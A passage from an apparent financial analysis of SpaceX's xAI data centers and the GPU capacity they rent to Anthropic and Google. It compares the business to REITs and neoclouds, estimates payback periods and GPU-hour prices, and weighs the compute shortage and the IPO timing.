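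Those other customers would probably be AI companies too. SpaceX's filing does not identify its tenants' industries, as EconoTimes noted, but all three known tenants develop AI models. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argued in October that the AI investment boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology sector to pay for AI. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might leave when other possible tenants were also cutting back.

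## Does the business resemble a data-center landlord's, and does it pay?

xAI shares its buildings and its monthly fees with a landlord, but most of what it rents out is chips, which lose their value within years. That makes it closer to a neocloud than to a REIT. The business is very profitable at the prices Anthropic and Google have agreed to pay, and the rented machines could earn back their cost in roughly 10 to 17 months. The weak point is that neither customer has promised to stay for 17 months.

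### What US law requires of a REIT

REIT is a tax status that lets a company deduct its dividends from its taxable income, so the company usually pays little corporate tax and its shareholders pay tax on the dividends instead. To keep the status, the company must hold at least 75 percent of its assets in real estate, cash or government securities. At least 75 percent of its gross income must come from real estate, mainly rent and mortgage interest, and at least 95 percent from those sources plus other dividends and interest. It must also pay out at least 90 percent of its taxable income each year, not counting capital gains.

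A company like xAI would have trouble counting rent from its chips as real estate income, because tax law treats GPUs as equipment. A landlord can include a little equipment in a lease, but if it accounts for more than 15 percent of the rent, the equipment's share doesn't count as income from real estate.

*Data Centers*, a 2026 paper by Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, puts the typical cost of a modern 200-megawatt site for AI training at $8.2 billion. That includes $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure, and $5.6 billion for the computers. If Colossus has a similar mix, only about a third of it is real estate, so it would fail the asset test even if SpaceX put it into a separate company without the rockets and satellites.

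Alderson was comparing SpaceX to a REIT, not suggesting that it had applied for REIT status. But the tests describe a business that owns long-lived property and pays most of its profit to shareholders.

### How data-center landlords work

Digital Realty, the largest data-center REIT, has about 4.2 gigawatts of capacity, and Equinix has about 3.9. Both provide space, electricity, cooling and security, and their customers usually install their own servers. Large data-center leases have traditionally run for 10 to 15 years, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, though Equinix also rents many small spaces on shorter terms.

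*Financing the Data Center Boom*, a memo for the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues, 2026), describes the simplest version of the landlord's business as a "powered shell", a building with electricity that the tenant fills with computers. The large cloud companies often sign "triple-net" leases, under which the tenant also pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance. The tenant owns the chips, so the landlord has little to lose when a new generation comes out. The landlord still runs some risk, because newer chips may need more power and cooling than the building can supply, and a tenant may prefer to move to a newer site.

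Measured AI's *Neoclouds* gives an example from Ward County, Texas. Ionic Digital, which emerged from a bitcoin miner's bankruptcy, owns the site and its grid connection. It has leased both to the neocloud Nscale for a term of ten and a half years, and Nscale pays for construction as well as the usual triple-net costs. Nscale plans to install about 104,000 Nvidia GPUs and sell the computing capacity to Microsoft. Nvidia has guaranteed the first five years of Nscale's rent, up to $860 million, because a lender would be reluctant to finance such a building on a young private company's promise to pay.

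Ionic's base rent is $65 a month per kilowatt. WhiteFiber, which supplies Nscale with data-center space in North Carolina, gets about $157 per kilowatt of computer load, plus electricity and property taxes. If Google's GPUs in SpaceX's data centers draw about a fifth of a gigawatt, as Cape Fear Advisors estimated, Google is paying SpaceX about $4,600 per kilowatt, which is about 30 times what WhiteFiber gets and 70 times what Ionic gets. Nearly all of Google's money is therefore for the use of computers rather than the building.

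### Neoclouds and hyperscalers

A neocloud operates one layer above the landlord. It buys GPUs, usually with borrowed money, installs them in buildings that mostly belong to someone else, and rents out the GPUs in large blocks. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, had 49 data centers in March 2026 and leased essentially all of them from landlords.

Neoclouds commit to buildings for 10 to 15 years, but Measured AI estimates that new GPUs command premium prices for only two to five, which leaves neoclouds with obligations that outlast their best income. CoreWeave reduces that risk with long customer contracts, including a commitment from Meta of about $21 billion through 2032. At the end of June, CoreWeave had $104 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

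Hyperscalers have traditionally owned the buildings and the chips. They use much of the capacity for their own products and rent out the rest. They can pay for it from established businesses such as software, advertising and retail, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have very high credit ratings. Hyperscalers have recently begun to lease more of their buildings, partly because the cost has outgrown their operating cash flow and partly to stay flexible.

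### Why "neocloud" is the better label

xAI combines the work of Ionic and Nscale. It has its own buildings and gas turbines in the Memphis area, fills the buildings with GPUs, and sells the use of complete computers to AI developers. Among the six neoclouds that Measured AI profiled, some are building gigawatt-scale sites of their own, but none of these will have power before 2027. xAI is already at that scale.

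| | Data-center REIT | Neocloud such as CoreWeave | Hyperscaler | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main assets | Land, buildings and power | GPUs, mostly in leased buildings | Buildings and chips, with more leasing recently | Buildings, gas turbines and GPUs |
| Useful life | Decades | About 4 to 6 years for GPUs | Both | Both, but chips probably make up most of the cost |
| Customer's commitment | Traditionally 10 to 15 years | Often several years | From an hour to several years | About three years on paper, with 90 days' notice after a lock-in |
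| Use of profits | At least 90% of taxable income goes to shareholders | New capacity and debt payments | Mostly investment | Investment |
| Main security for lenders | Property and long leases | GPUs and customer contracts | The whole company | The whole company |
| Who loses when chips age | The tenant | The neocloud, once the customer's contract ends | The hyperscaler | SpaceX |

xAI most resembles a REIT in what it owns and how it charges. It controls scarce land and power, and it collects a fixed fee however much the customer uses the machines. It does not resemble a REIT at all in paying out income to shareholders. In August Bret Johnsen listed SpaceX's priorities for its money as Starship, new satellites and AI compute, all of which are investments.

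xAI could also be called a small hyperscaler, because it trains and runs its own models in the same data centers and SpaceX has Starlink to support it. But SpaceX depends on two customers for nearly all its rent, while hyperscalers sell computing to a great many. The Next Web used the term "neocloud" when it reported SpaceX's second-quarter results, and SpaceX's own term, "cloud services agreement," also suggests a cloud business.

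xAI would already be the largest neocloud by revenue. Measured AI put the revenue of all neoclouds at about $12 billion a quarter in mid-2026, with six other companies earning most of it. At full delivery, Anthropic and Google will together pay SpaceX about the same amount.

### Alderson's payback sum

Alderson calculated an 18-month payback by dividing a cost of about $40 billion by $2.17 billion a month, assuming both customers paid in full from the first day. The full fees began later, in July for Anthropic and October for Google. SpaceX received about $1.5 billion from its largest customer in the second quarter, and Anthropic's original contract would have brought in another $3.75 billion by the end of September. Recovering the remaining $34.7 billion at the combined rate would take 16 more months, for a payback of 21 months from May 2026. This estimate excludes Anthropic's later expansion,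 because the extra rent came with extra machines.

Running costs lengthen the payback further. Alderson separately estimated that electricity would cost at most about 1 percent of Anthropic's fee. He assumed 300 megawatts running all year, or about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $160 million at Tennessee's industrial price of around 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. He thought the gas for Colossus's own turbines would cost only about $90 million.

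That estimate compared Anthropic's whole fee with the cost of power for Colossus 1 alone. Anthropic's original contract also covered about 105,000 GPUs that were probably at Colossus 2, and Google's machines need power too. All these machines together might draw 0.7 gigawatts, which would cost about $370 million a year at Alderson's grid price. That is 1.4 percent of the two customers' $26 billion, so his conclusion still holds.

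SpaceX does not publish what it spends on staff and maintenance for the rented machines, but its accounts set an upper limit. Excluding depreciation and stock-based pay, the entire AI segment cost about $1.4 billion to run in each of the first two quarters of 2026, a rate of $5.6 billion a year. That paid for Grok's researchers and X as well as the data centers. Allowing 10 percent of the rent, or $2.6 billion a year, for electricity, staff and maintenance is therefore probably generous, and it lengthens the payback to about 23 months.

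### Depreciation

A payback calculation should exclude depreciation. Depreciation spreads the machines' original cost over their life, so subtracting it from the rent and then asking when the rent will cover that cost would count the same money twice. Depreciation does matter for profit, because a business that has only recovered its money by the time its machines become worthless has earned nothing.

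The answer depends on how long the chips last. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the life of GPUs at 4 to 6 years and that of power equipment at 30 to 35. Kohli and colleagues say AI chips last about seven years on average, but note that some people expect as little as three.

If Alderson's $40 billion splits between computers and everything else in the same proportions as at Van Nieuwerburgh's model site, and the computers last five years and everything else 30, depreciation would be about $5.9 billion a year. After depreciation and the allowance for running costs, the original rents would leave a profit of about $17.6 billion a year before interest and tax. That profit would be about $13.9 billion if the computers lasted three years and about $19.1 billion if they lasted seven.

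These figures are in line with SpaceX's accounts. In its prospectus, SpaceX reported depreciation and amortization of $1.49 billion for the AI segment in the first quarter of 2026, or about $6 billion a year, although this includes X. The charge was $771 million in the same quarter a year earlier, and it will keep rising as SpaceX adds machines.

So Alderson was right that the deals are extremely profitable at face value, even with short-lived chips. But all these profits depend on the rent staying at its present level for as long as the chips last.

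### The cost of the rented machines

Alderson compared the rent from part of the fleet with the cost of the whole fleet. Anthropic and Google had rented perhaps 0.7 gigawatts, while SpaceX had 1.0 gigawatt in March and 1.4 in June. xAI was using much of the rest for Grok. His calculation shows how long the rent would take to pay for everything in Memphis, including Grok's share, so it understates how profitable the rental business is by itself.

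A fairer test of the rental business counts only the cost of what customers rent. Van Nieuwerburgh's model site costs $41 million per megawatt, which would put the 0.7 gigawatts they rent at about $29 billion. Kohli and colleagues estimate $21 million to $31 million per megawatt including servers, or $15 billion to $22 billion in total. With Google's later start and the same allowance for running costs, the rent would cover the cost of the machines in 10 to 17 months.

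SpaceX's actual cost is hard to establish. Its AI capex was $26.5 billion from 2023 to March 2026, but it also leases equipment from Valor, the investment firm of one of its directors, under arrangements worth about $20 billion. If that capex figure excludes the leased equipment, Alderson's $40 billion estimate may have been closer to the actual cost than the figure suggests.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* was far more optimistic. It calculated that Anthropic's fee would repay the capex in under a month, and in 2.2 months even if the machines cost twice as much as SpaceX had disclosed. But the disclosed cost probably covered the buildings and power without the chips. Anthropic's fee over 2.2 months is only $2.75 billion, or about $8,500 for each of its 325,000 GPUs, including the building. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures suggest that the computers alone would cost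 several times that.

### Can new capacity pay for itself in a year?

On the August investor call, Johnsen said new spending on compute was paying for itself in less than a year. He compared this spending to cost of goods sold, the accounting term for what a shop pays for the goods it sells, because the money came back so fast.

Google's contract makes it plausible that renting out data centers is profitable for xAI. Google pays $11 billion a year for about 0.2 gigawatts, and a site of that size costs $8.2 billion in Van Nieuwerburgh's model. After running costs, the rent would cover the building and the chips in about 10 months.

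SpaceX's spending also roughly fits the claim. It spent $32.2 billion on AI compute in the second and third quarters. Google's contract and the increase in Anthropic's fee will add about $2.8 billion a month, or $33 billion a year, to what Anthropic originally agreed to pay. If the spending bought exactly the machines that earn this new rent, SpaceX would recover the money in just under 12 months ignoring running costs, or about 13 months including them. This estimate can only be approximate, because some of the spending was for Grok or for machines that were not yet running, and some of Anthropic's extra GPUs may already have been in place.

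Musk was less definite than Johnsen on the same call. He guessed that Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, would bring in $30 to $50 per watt, presumably each year. Google pays about $55. At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost of $41 per watt, Musk's range gives a payback of 10 to 16 months, so only the upper part of the range supports Johnsen's claim. The payback would be shorter if SpaceX builds more cheaply than other companies, as it says it does.

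The rental business will keep using more cash than it brings in for as long as SpaceX expands at its current rate and rent does not grow further, even if each machine pays for itself quickly. At full delivery, Anthropic and Google will pay about $12 billion a quarter, which leaves nearly $11 billion after running costs. SpaceX's AI capex was $16.4 billion in the third quarter, EconoTimes reported, and Johnsen had told investors to expect total capex to stay near its second-quarter level for the rest of the year.

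SpaceX's shares fell by as much as 11 percent in August after the company reported far more capital spending than Wall Street had expected.

### What 90 days' notice does to the sum

Once a lock-in ends, SpaceX can be sure of only about three months' rent from that customer at any time. Three months' rent from Anthropic and Google comes to $6.5 billion at the original prices. At the prices due from December, it comes to $12 billion, still less than SpaceX's AI capex for one quarter.

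For now, the lock-ins give SpaceX somewhat more protection. Anthropic's payments since May and the minimum it still owes total $22 billion to $32 billion, depending on how its fee divides between its two agreements. Google's minimum adds about $5.5 billion. SpaceX can therefore count on $27 billion to $38 billion, compared with AI capex of $58.8 billion from 2023 to September 2026.

The gap between the time needed to recover a site's cost and the time a tenant has committed to is clearest in Google's contract. Google's rent would take about 10 months to cover the cost of a site like the one Van Nieuwerburgh describes, but Google has committed to only six months.

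CoreWeave collects much less rent than SpaceX but has far more revenue under contract. Its revenue was $2.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with roughly $5.7 billion of rent for SpaceX in the third. CoreWeave has $104 billion of contracted revenue, while SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE, could count $14.1 billion from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter. SpaceX's backlog for the whole company, including rocket launches, was $47.5 billion at the end of June.

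Landlords who accept short leases usually ask for other protection. Meta sold 80 percent of Hyperion, a very large data center in Louisiana, to the investment firm Blue Owl and will rent it back on five consecutive four-year leases. If Meta leaves early and the site sells for less than an agreed value, Meta must pay the difference. SpaceX has disclosed no such guarantee from Anthropic or Google.

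SpaceX can benefit from short notice too. When rents are rising, it can ask for a higher price or find another customer, and Johnsen said in August that each new agreement had been on better terms than the last. But SpaceX bears more risk, because if rents fall, Anthropic and Google can leave or bargain for a lower price within three months, while SpaceX has already paid for the GPUs.

A customer might also be unable to pay. AI developers usually rent through the large cloud companies, as Van Nieuwerburgh pointed out, so a landlord can rely on Microsoft's or Amazon's credit. Anthropic, however, rents directly from SpaceX. In March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh listed the collapse of a large AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, as a danger for data-center owners. Two months later, xAI was also exposed to that risk as a landlord.

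### What happens when the chips age

GPUs usually become uneconomic before they break. Nvidia's newer chips do more work with the same electricity and space, so customers pay less for the old ones. A landlord like Ionic can wait for its tenant to replace old chips, but SpaceX has to buy the replacements itself or accept a lower rent.

Rental prices for the H100, a 2022 chip that makes up a large part of Colossus 1, have been unpredictable. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites an index from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the chip's short-term rental price fell by about 57 percent between late 2023 and October 2025. But in another SemiAnalysis index, quoted by Measured AI, the price of one-year rentals rose 36 percent, from about $1.95 per GPU-hour in May 2025 to $2.65 a year later. The two indexes measure different kinds of contract, but together they suggest that a shortage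 can partly offset the effect of a chip's age on its rental price.

Anthropic's original contract works out at about $5.27 per GPU-hour, twice the H100 price. That average includes newer GB200s, which are worth more, so it does not show that Anthropic overpaid for the older chips. If Anthropic left and SpaceX could rent out the same 325,000 GPUs for only $2.65 an hour each, the rent would fall from $1.25 billion a month to about $630 million, and the rest of the payback would take twice as long. The lower rent would still comfortably cover the running costs, so SpaceX would lose money only if prices fell much further or the GPUs went without tenants for a long time.

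Musk expects old chips to hold their value. He argued in August that smaller models were becoming so capable that even an H100 might eventually run an AI comparable to a human engineer. He also said demand for memory chips was growing by 200 percent a year while output grew by 20 percent, which would keep compute scarce. But better small models could also let customers do the same work with fewer GPUs, so they would support high rents only if demand grew faster than efficiency.

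Van Nieuwerburgh noted that hyperscalers had lengthened the period over which they write off their equipment, which raises their reported profits, even though GPUs were improving quickly. If SpaceX assumed too long a life for its equipment, its AI segment's first operating profit would be overstated, and the loss would appear later.

### Lenders retreat from neoclouds

By October 2026 lenders had become much more cautious about companies that depend on GPU rental. CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt and only $5.5 billion in cash at the end of June, and it borrowed another $4.2 billion in September. In mid-October the price of insuring its debt against default reached a record. Osmonbekov reported that this price implied a more than 60 percent chance that CoreWeave would default within five years. Such figures tend to overstate the real odds, because sellers of the insurance also charge for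 taking the risk, but they show how expensive new borrowing could become.

That same month, the research firm Gartner predicted that 80 percent of neoclouds would stop operating by 2030. It calculated that data-center owners would need $8.6 trillion of revenue to cover their investment and financing costs, but forecast only $3.6 trillion from the AI products that depend on the data centers.

Feeley attributed the retreat to how quickly GPUs lose value. A neocloud borrows against its chips, and if they lose value faster than it repays the loan, they no longer cover the debt. He expected sites with working power connections to keep most of their value in a bankruptcy, and thought companies with strong credit and their own power would buy them cheaply. SpaceX has both, so by his reasoning it could gain from the neoclouds' troubles.

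Musk's claim that SpaceX is safer rests on its other income and on money it has already raised. He wrote that it had closed $40 billion of debt for GPUs. SpaceX also held $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, mostly from its IPO. In the second quarter it sold $25 billion of bonds with an average interest rate of 5.855 percent and an average life of 11.7 years. The bonds will on average outlast two generations of GPUs, but the whole company backs them, so SpaceX would not have to repay them early if the chips lost their value.

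This makes SpaceX a safer borrower than CoreWeave, though it doesn't make GPU rental itself any less risky. If rents collapsed, Starlink's profits would protect the bondholders, and SpaceX's shareholders would bear the loss.

Responding to the lenders' doubts, a CoreWeave spokesperson told Osmonbekov that lenders distinguish speculative capacity from companies with creditworthy customers and contracted revenue. In March, a contract with Meta had helped CoreWeave borrow $8.5 billion at about 5.9 percent, almost the same rate as SpaceX's bonds. Colossus would be harder to finance that way because Anthropic and Google can both leave within months.

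## Is a compute shortage driving the deals?

A compute shortage is largely driving the deals. In spring 2026, Anthropic and Google both had more demand than they could serve, and GPU rents rose steeply between late summer and early November. Rents have since fallen from their peaks, and Anthropic is reportedly giving up some of the older chips it rents from SpaceX. The shortage may therefore be easing just as both tenants gain the right to leave.

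### Anthropic's need for capacity

The clearest sign of Anthropic's compute shortage was that it penalized subscribers for using Claude at peak hours, which a company with idle machines would have no reason to do. By June, after capacity from Colossus 1 had allowed Anthropic to end the penalty, Alderson found that afternoon congestion had eased, though he still thought Claude was unreliable.

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second and $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. But the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss primarily to $5.0 billion spent on short-term compute, which almost certainly came from SpaceX, and $2.0 billion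 in charges for a donation-matching program.

The donation charge alone was more than three times Anthropic's loss, so the loss by itself is weak evidence of a shortage. The compute bill, which made up 29 percent of operating expenses, is better evidence. Anthropic would have broken even if compute had cost about 11 percent less.

Anthropic seems to have judged that going without the GPUs would cost it more than paying for them. Its operating margin, adjusted for stock-based pay and the donations, fell from 19 to 15 percent, largely because of the short-term compute. Anthropic also sold much more, so its adjusted profit in dollars still rose slightly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

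Anthropic's prices fit a shortage less well. A seller that can't meet demand would normally raise its prices, yet price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Newer models may have been cheaper to run, or Anthropic may have been responding to competitors' price cuts, as Nolan suggested. It needed more GPUs but could not simply pass their cost on to its customers.

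### Why Google needed "bridge capacity"

Google is a more surprising tenant. It designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and The Next Web noted that, by some estimates, Google is the largest single owner of AI compute. Google's annual fee to SpaceX is only about 6 percent of the more than $180 billion in capital expenditure it planned for 2026.

But even Google takes time to build a data center, and it says it needed the GPUs only as a short-term bridge for Gemini Enterprise. Google signed in June and agreed to wait until the end of September for the last of the 110,000 GPUs, which suggests that it had no quicker way to get that many.

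Some of the pressure came from Google's own sales. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud over several years, and Rijo reported that this figure rose by almost $7 billion in the week between Anthropic's two IPO filings. Google is therefore selling compute to one competitor of its Gemini models while renting GPUs from another. It could presumably have kept more of its capacity for Gemini by giving up cloud revenue.

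Google also owns part of SpaceX, so its statement isn't conclusive. If Google requested more GPUs after the IPO, that would be stronger evidence that it needed them. According to 黄, Musk wrote in late November that Google had expressed interest in renting more, but Musk is selling the capacity.

### The price per GPU-hour

Dividing the monthly fee by the number of GPUs, and then by the 730 hours in an average month, gives a price that can be compared with market rents:

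Price per GPU-hour = monthly fee ÷ (number of GPUs × 730)

Google's $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs works out to $11.46 per GPU-hour. Anthropic's original $1.25 billion a month works out to $5.27 for the 325,000 GPUs it paid for. Dividing by only the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 would give a misleading $7.78. Outsiders can't calculate the rate for Anthropic's larger deal because neither company has disclosed how many GPUs it includes.

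There is no single market rent to compare these with, because the published indexes often disagree. In mid-October an index of actual neocloud rentals put the H100 at $2.74 per hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For the B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, the index provider Ornn put the rent at $8.92 in early December and SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62, according to Сизов (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article.

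| Rental | Price per GPU-hour | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, original contract, 325,000 mixed GPUs | $5.27 | Signed May 2026 | Calculated from SpaceX's filings |
| Google, 110,000 GPUs of undisclosed type | $11.46 | Signed June 2026 | Calculated from The Next Web |
| H100, one-year rental | $2.65 | May 2026 | Measured AI |
| H100, neocloud transactions | $2.74 | Mid-October 2026 | EconoTimes |
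| B200, two indexes | $5.52 and $6.38 | Early September 2026 | Сизов |
| B200, the same two indexes | $6.62 and $8.92 | Early December 2026 | Сизов |

Google's price appears to have been high when it signed. At $11.46, it is 80 to 108 percent above the B200 rents of early September, the closest available to the signing date. But SpaceX has not said which chips Google gets. If they are B300s, a more powerful Blackwell model, Google's price would briefly have been 20 percent below the market in mid-October, when Ornn's B300 rent peaked at about $14.30. By late November, that rent had fallen to just under $11, slightly less than Google's price.

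Anthropic's premium is even harder to estimate because its original contract mixed old and new chips. In November SemiAnalysis put SpaceX's price for large Blackwell customers at roughly $10 to $12 per GPU per hour. If Anthropic paid $11 from the start for the roughly 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, those GPUs accounted for about $840 million of its monthly fee. The rest of the fee works out to about $2.50 per hour for each GPU at Colossus 1, close to the May rent for an H100.

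If Anthropic instead paid $6 for the newer chips, about the B200 price in early September, it paid about $4.90 per GPU at Colossus 1. That is nearly twice the H100 rent, although some of the GPUs there are H200s and GB200s, which are worth more. The published numbers are therefore consistent with either a large premium or almost none.

A premium over the market rent would be consistent with a shortage, but it could have other causes. Anthropic and Google each rented an unusually large number of GPUs and can leave early, and both of those could justify a higher price. A premium also wouldn't show that anyone inflated the price to help SpaceX's IPO. The lack of a premium wouldn't rule out a shortage, because a shortage raises the market rent too. The rise in rents over time is better evidence. Between early September and early December, the B200's rent rose 40 percent in Ornn's index and 20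 percent in SemiAnalysis's.

### What limits supply

A data center needs chips, memory, electricity and permits, and a delay in any one can hold up the rest. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced GPUs as well as chips for many of Nvidia's competitors. The GPUs also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked next to the processor so data can reach it quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. New factories for either kind of chip take years to build.

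Getting electricity can take just as long. A large AI site uses as much power as a city, and the local utility may have to build new lines or power plants before connecting it. Operators can install their own gas turbines, as xAI did, but they then need air-quality permits and have to wait for the turbines. Companies therefore have to plan far ahead. For example, Anthropic is leasing about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf site in Kentucky. TeraWulf recorded the lease in a July 2026 filing and will deliver the capacity across 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

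Musk told investors in August that memory was the limiting factor. SpaceX plans to have more power and cooling than its GPUs need, because the GPUs are the expensive part. Musk assumed that about a quarter of SpaceX's power projects would finish late.

The bottleneck may soon move from chips to power. In June JPMorgan estimated that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) warned that chip makers might supply more chips than data centers can install.

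That would create a surplus of chips but not necessarily of compute, because servers without power can't compete with SpaceX's. Nvidia might have to lower its prices while operators of working data centers kept charging high rents. This would benefit a landlord that already has power and is still buying GPUs.

### Does demand grow ten times as fast as supply?

Musk gave no source for his August claim that demand was growing by 200 percent a year and memory output by 20 percent. He was answering an analyst who had asked whether SpaceX could keep charging premium prices, so he had an interest in predicting a long shortage.

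The 20 percent figure is a poor measure of how fast AI compute is growing. Musk was talking about total memory output, and manufacturers can shift production from memory for phones and laptops to memory for AI chips. JPMorgan's figures imply that shipments of AI chips will grow by 61 percent in 2026 and 43 percent in 2027. Newer chips are also more powerful than the ones they replace, so compute should grow faster than the number of chips.

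Growth of 200 percent a year, or a tripling, is more plausible. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Paid use of large AI models, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), rose 79 percent between October and November. But average prices fell 39 percent, so spending rose only 8 percent, compared with 40 percent the month before, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Even 8 percent a month would compound to about 150 percent over a year.

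None of these figures measures demand for GPUs directly. Models are becoming more efficient, so developers can produce more tokens with the same machines, and lower prices encourage people to use more tokens. Still, if demand tripled while chip shipments rose by 43 percent, customers would want about twice as much as the industry could supply, without counting improvements in the chips. Musk was probably right that demand was growing faster than supply in August, but he overstated the difference.

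The trend may also be hard to sustain because GPU rents have risen during 2026 while token prices have fallen, as Phillips (2026) pointed out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Parekh put the rise in B200 rents since late August at 48 percent and the fall in Anthropic's token prices at 49 percent. A developer facing both changes would need to sell almost three times as many tokens from each GPU to cover the same share of its rent. Better software can provide some of that increase, but AI companies will eventually stop renting GPUs that cost more than they bring in.

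### Falling rents in November

On November 24, SemiAnalysis told its clients that prices for Nvidia's chips were beginning to cool more broadly. Its first example was SpaceX, which had cut its asking price for small groups of Blackwell GPUs from about $15–$15.50 per hour to $10–$12. Small customers had been paying extra because GPUs were scarce. They now pay about the same as Anthropic and Google, according to SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a stock-forum repost of a report by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe.

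SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of the older H200s. SpaceX was already offering them to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 per chip per hour, 23 percent below the market rent of $6.53. The discount suggests that SpaceX expects H200 rents to fall further. At $5, the chips would earn about $180 million a month, or 6 percent of the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic is due to pay from December, so SpaceX could easily absorb the loss if Anthropic returned only these chips.

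Musk replied on X that SpaceX's average rental price was rising. He said deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's account, which covered small clusters. Developers need large, tightly connected clusters to train leading models, and few companies can supply them. But SpaceX has not published its average price, so outsiders can't check Musk's claim.

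Rents had fallen elsewhere too. In Ornn's index, the B200 was down 9 percent on November 23 from its early November peak, the H200 16 percent, and the B300 24 percent from mid-October. The decline was uneven. In the week to November 28, one measure of the B200's rent rose 4.7 percent while the B300's fell 5.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

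Short-term rents for chips fell partly because a new American rule stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centers in Southeast Asia, so the owners of those chips need other customers. Ornn's head of markets described the fall as a one-time drop, and the head of research at Silicon Data, another index provider, saw no effect on demand. The head of the neocloud General Compute estimated that about 1 gigawatt of capacity might return to the market, which he considered a lot but too little to cause an extreme glut, Сизов reported.

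But the rule can't explain everything. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had overcommitted to. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, also from The Information, described a sudden "overhang of supply". If companies rented extra GPUs because they feared running short, the shortage itself created some of the earlier demand, and that demand could disappear quickly once they expect rents to fall.

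For now, this looks like a correction after a very steep rise. At early December rents, a cloud company could recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months, according to 中财网. Such high rents make SpaceX's contracts very profitable, but they also encourage competitors to build more and help finance that construction. Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to help its cloud customers pay for it.

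### How long will the shortage last?

Both tenants expect much more capacity of their own. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts under a ten-year agreement, and InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* put Anthropic's supply of Google's TPUs at about 3.5 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031. Anthropic is also developing its own infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct. In June, Google expected to increase its capital expenditure significantly in 2027.

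SpaceX will also add to the supply. It expected to have just over 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and Musk predicted that it would have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 a year later. He has often missed his deadlines, but even with 5 gigawatts, SpaceX would need to find a use for more than twice as much compute as it had a year earlier, while other companies are also opening new sites.

In early November, Anthropic executives told analysts that the SpaceX lease would not continue past mid-2027, 黄 reported. Musk answered that SpaceX would be happy to have the capacity back. A few days later, he said Anthropic had told him it would very likely keep renting and wanted far more capacity.

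Both sides had reasons to say what they did. Anthropic was trying to convince investors that its costs would fall, and a threat to leave could help it negotiate a lower rent. Musk wanted investors to believe that the rent would continue. Anthropic's version fits better with its filing and with the return of the H200s. But much of its cheaper capacity may not arrive until after September 2027, so Anthropic could return old chips and still need some of SpaceX's newer ones for a while.

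On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay temporarily reduces the compute Anthropic needs for training, but it is weak evidence about the shortage, because smaller-scale research continues and Anthropic can use many of the same GPUs to serve customers in the meantime.

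Rents for older chips will probably keep falling in the first half of 2027, as Anthropic returns its H200s and Nvidia's Rubin chips start arriving in large numbers. Large clusters of new chips may stay scarce for longer because they also need power and buildings. The first test of whether the shortage persists will come early in the year, when Anthropic and Google can give notice. If Anthropic keeps the newer GPUs at the current price, that will mean it still can't get enough compute elsewhere. If it stays only after SpaceX lowers the rent, the shortage will have eased, even though the data centers are full.

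## Were the deals arranged to raise SpaceX's value before its IPO?

The IPO probably influenced when SpaceX signed the deals and how prominently it presented them to investors, but it does not explain why the deals exist. Anthropic and Google needed the GPUs, and Anthropic agreed to rent far more of them after the IPO. Google's motives are harder to judge because it owns enough SpaceX stock to gain from a higher share price.

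### The case for suspicion

SpaceX filed confidentially for its IPO on April 1, 2026, seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion. At the time, its AI segment was losing more than $2 billion a quarter. Anthropic announced its deal on May 6, and the prospectus followed on May 20. SpaceX signed and disclosed the Google deal on June 5, and its shares began trading on June 12. Both customers could leave within months, so the contracts only had to last through the IPO.

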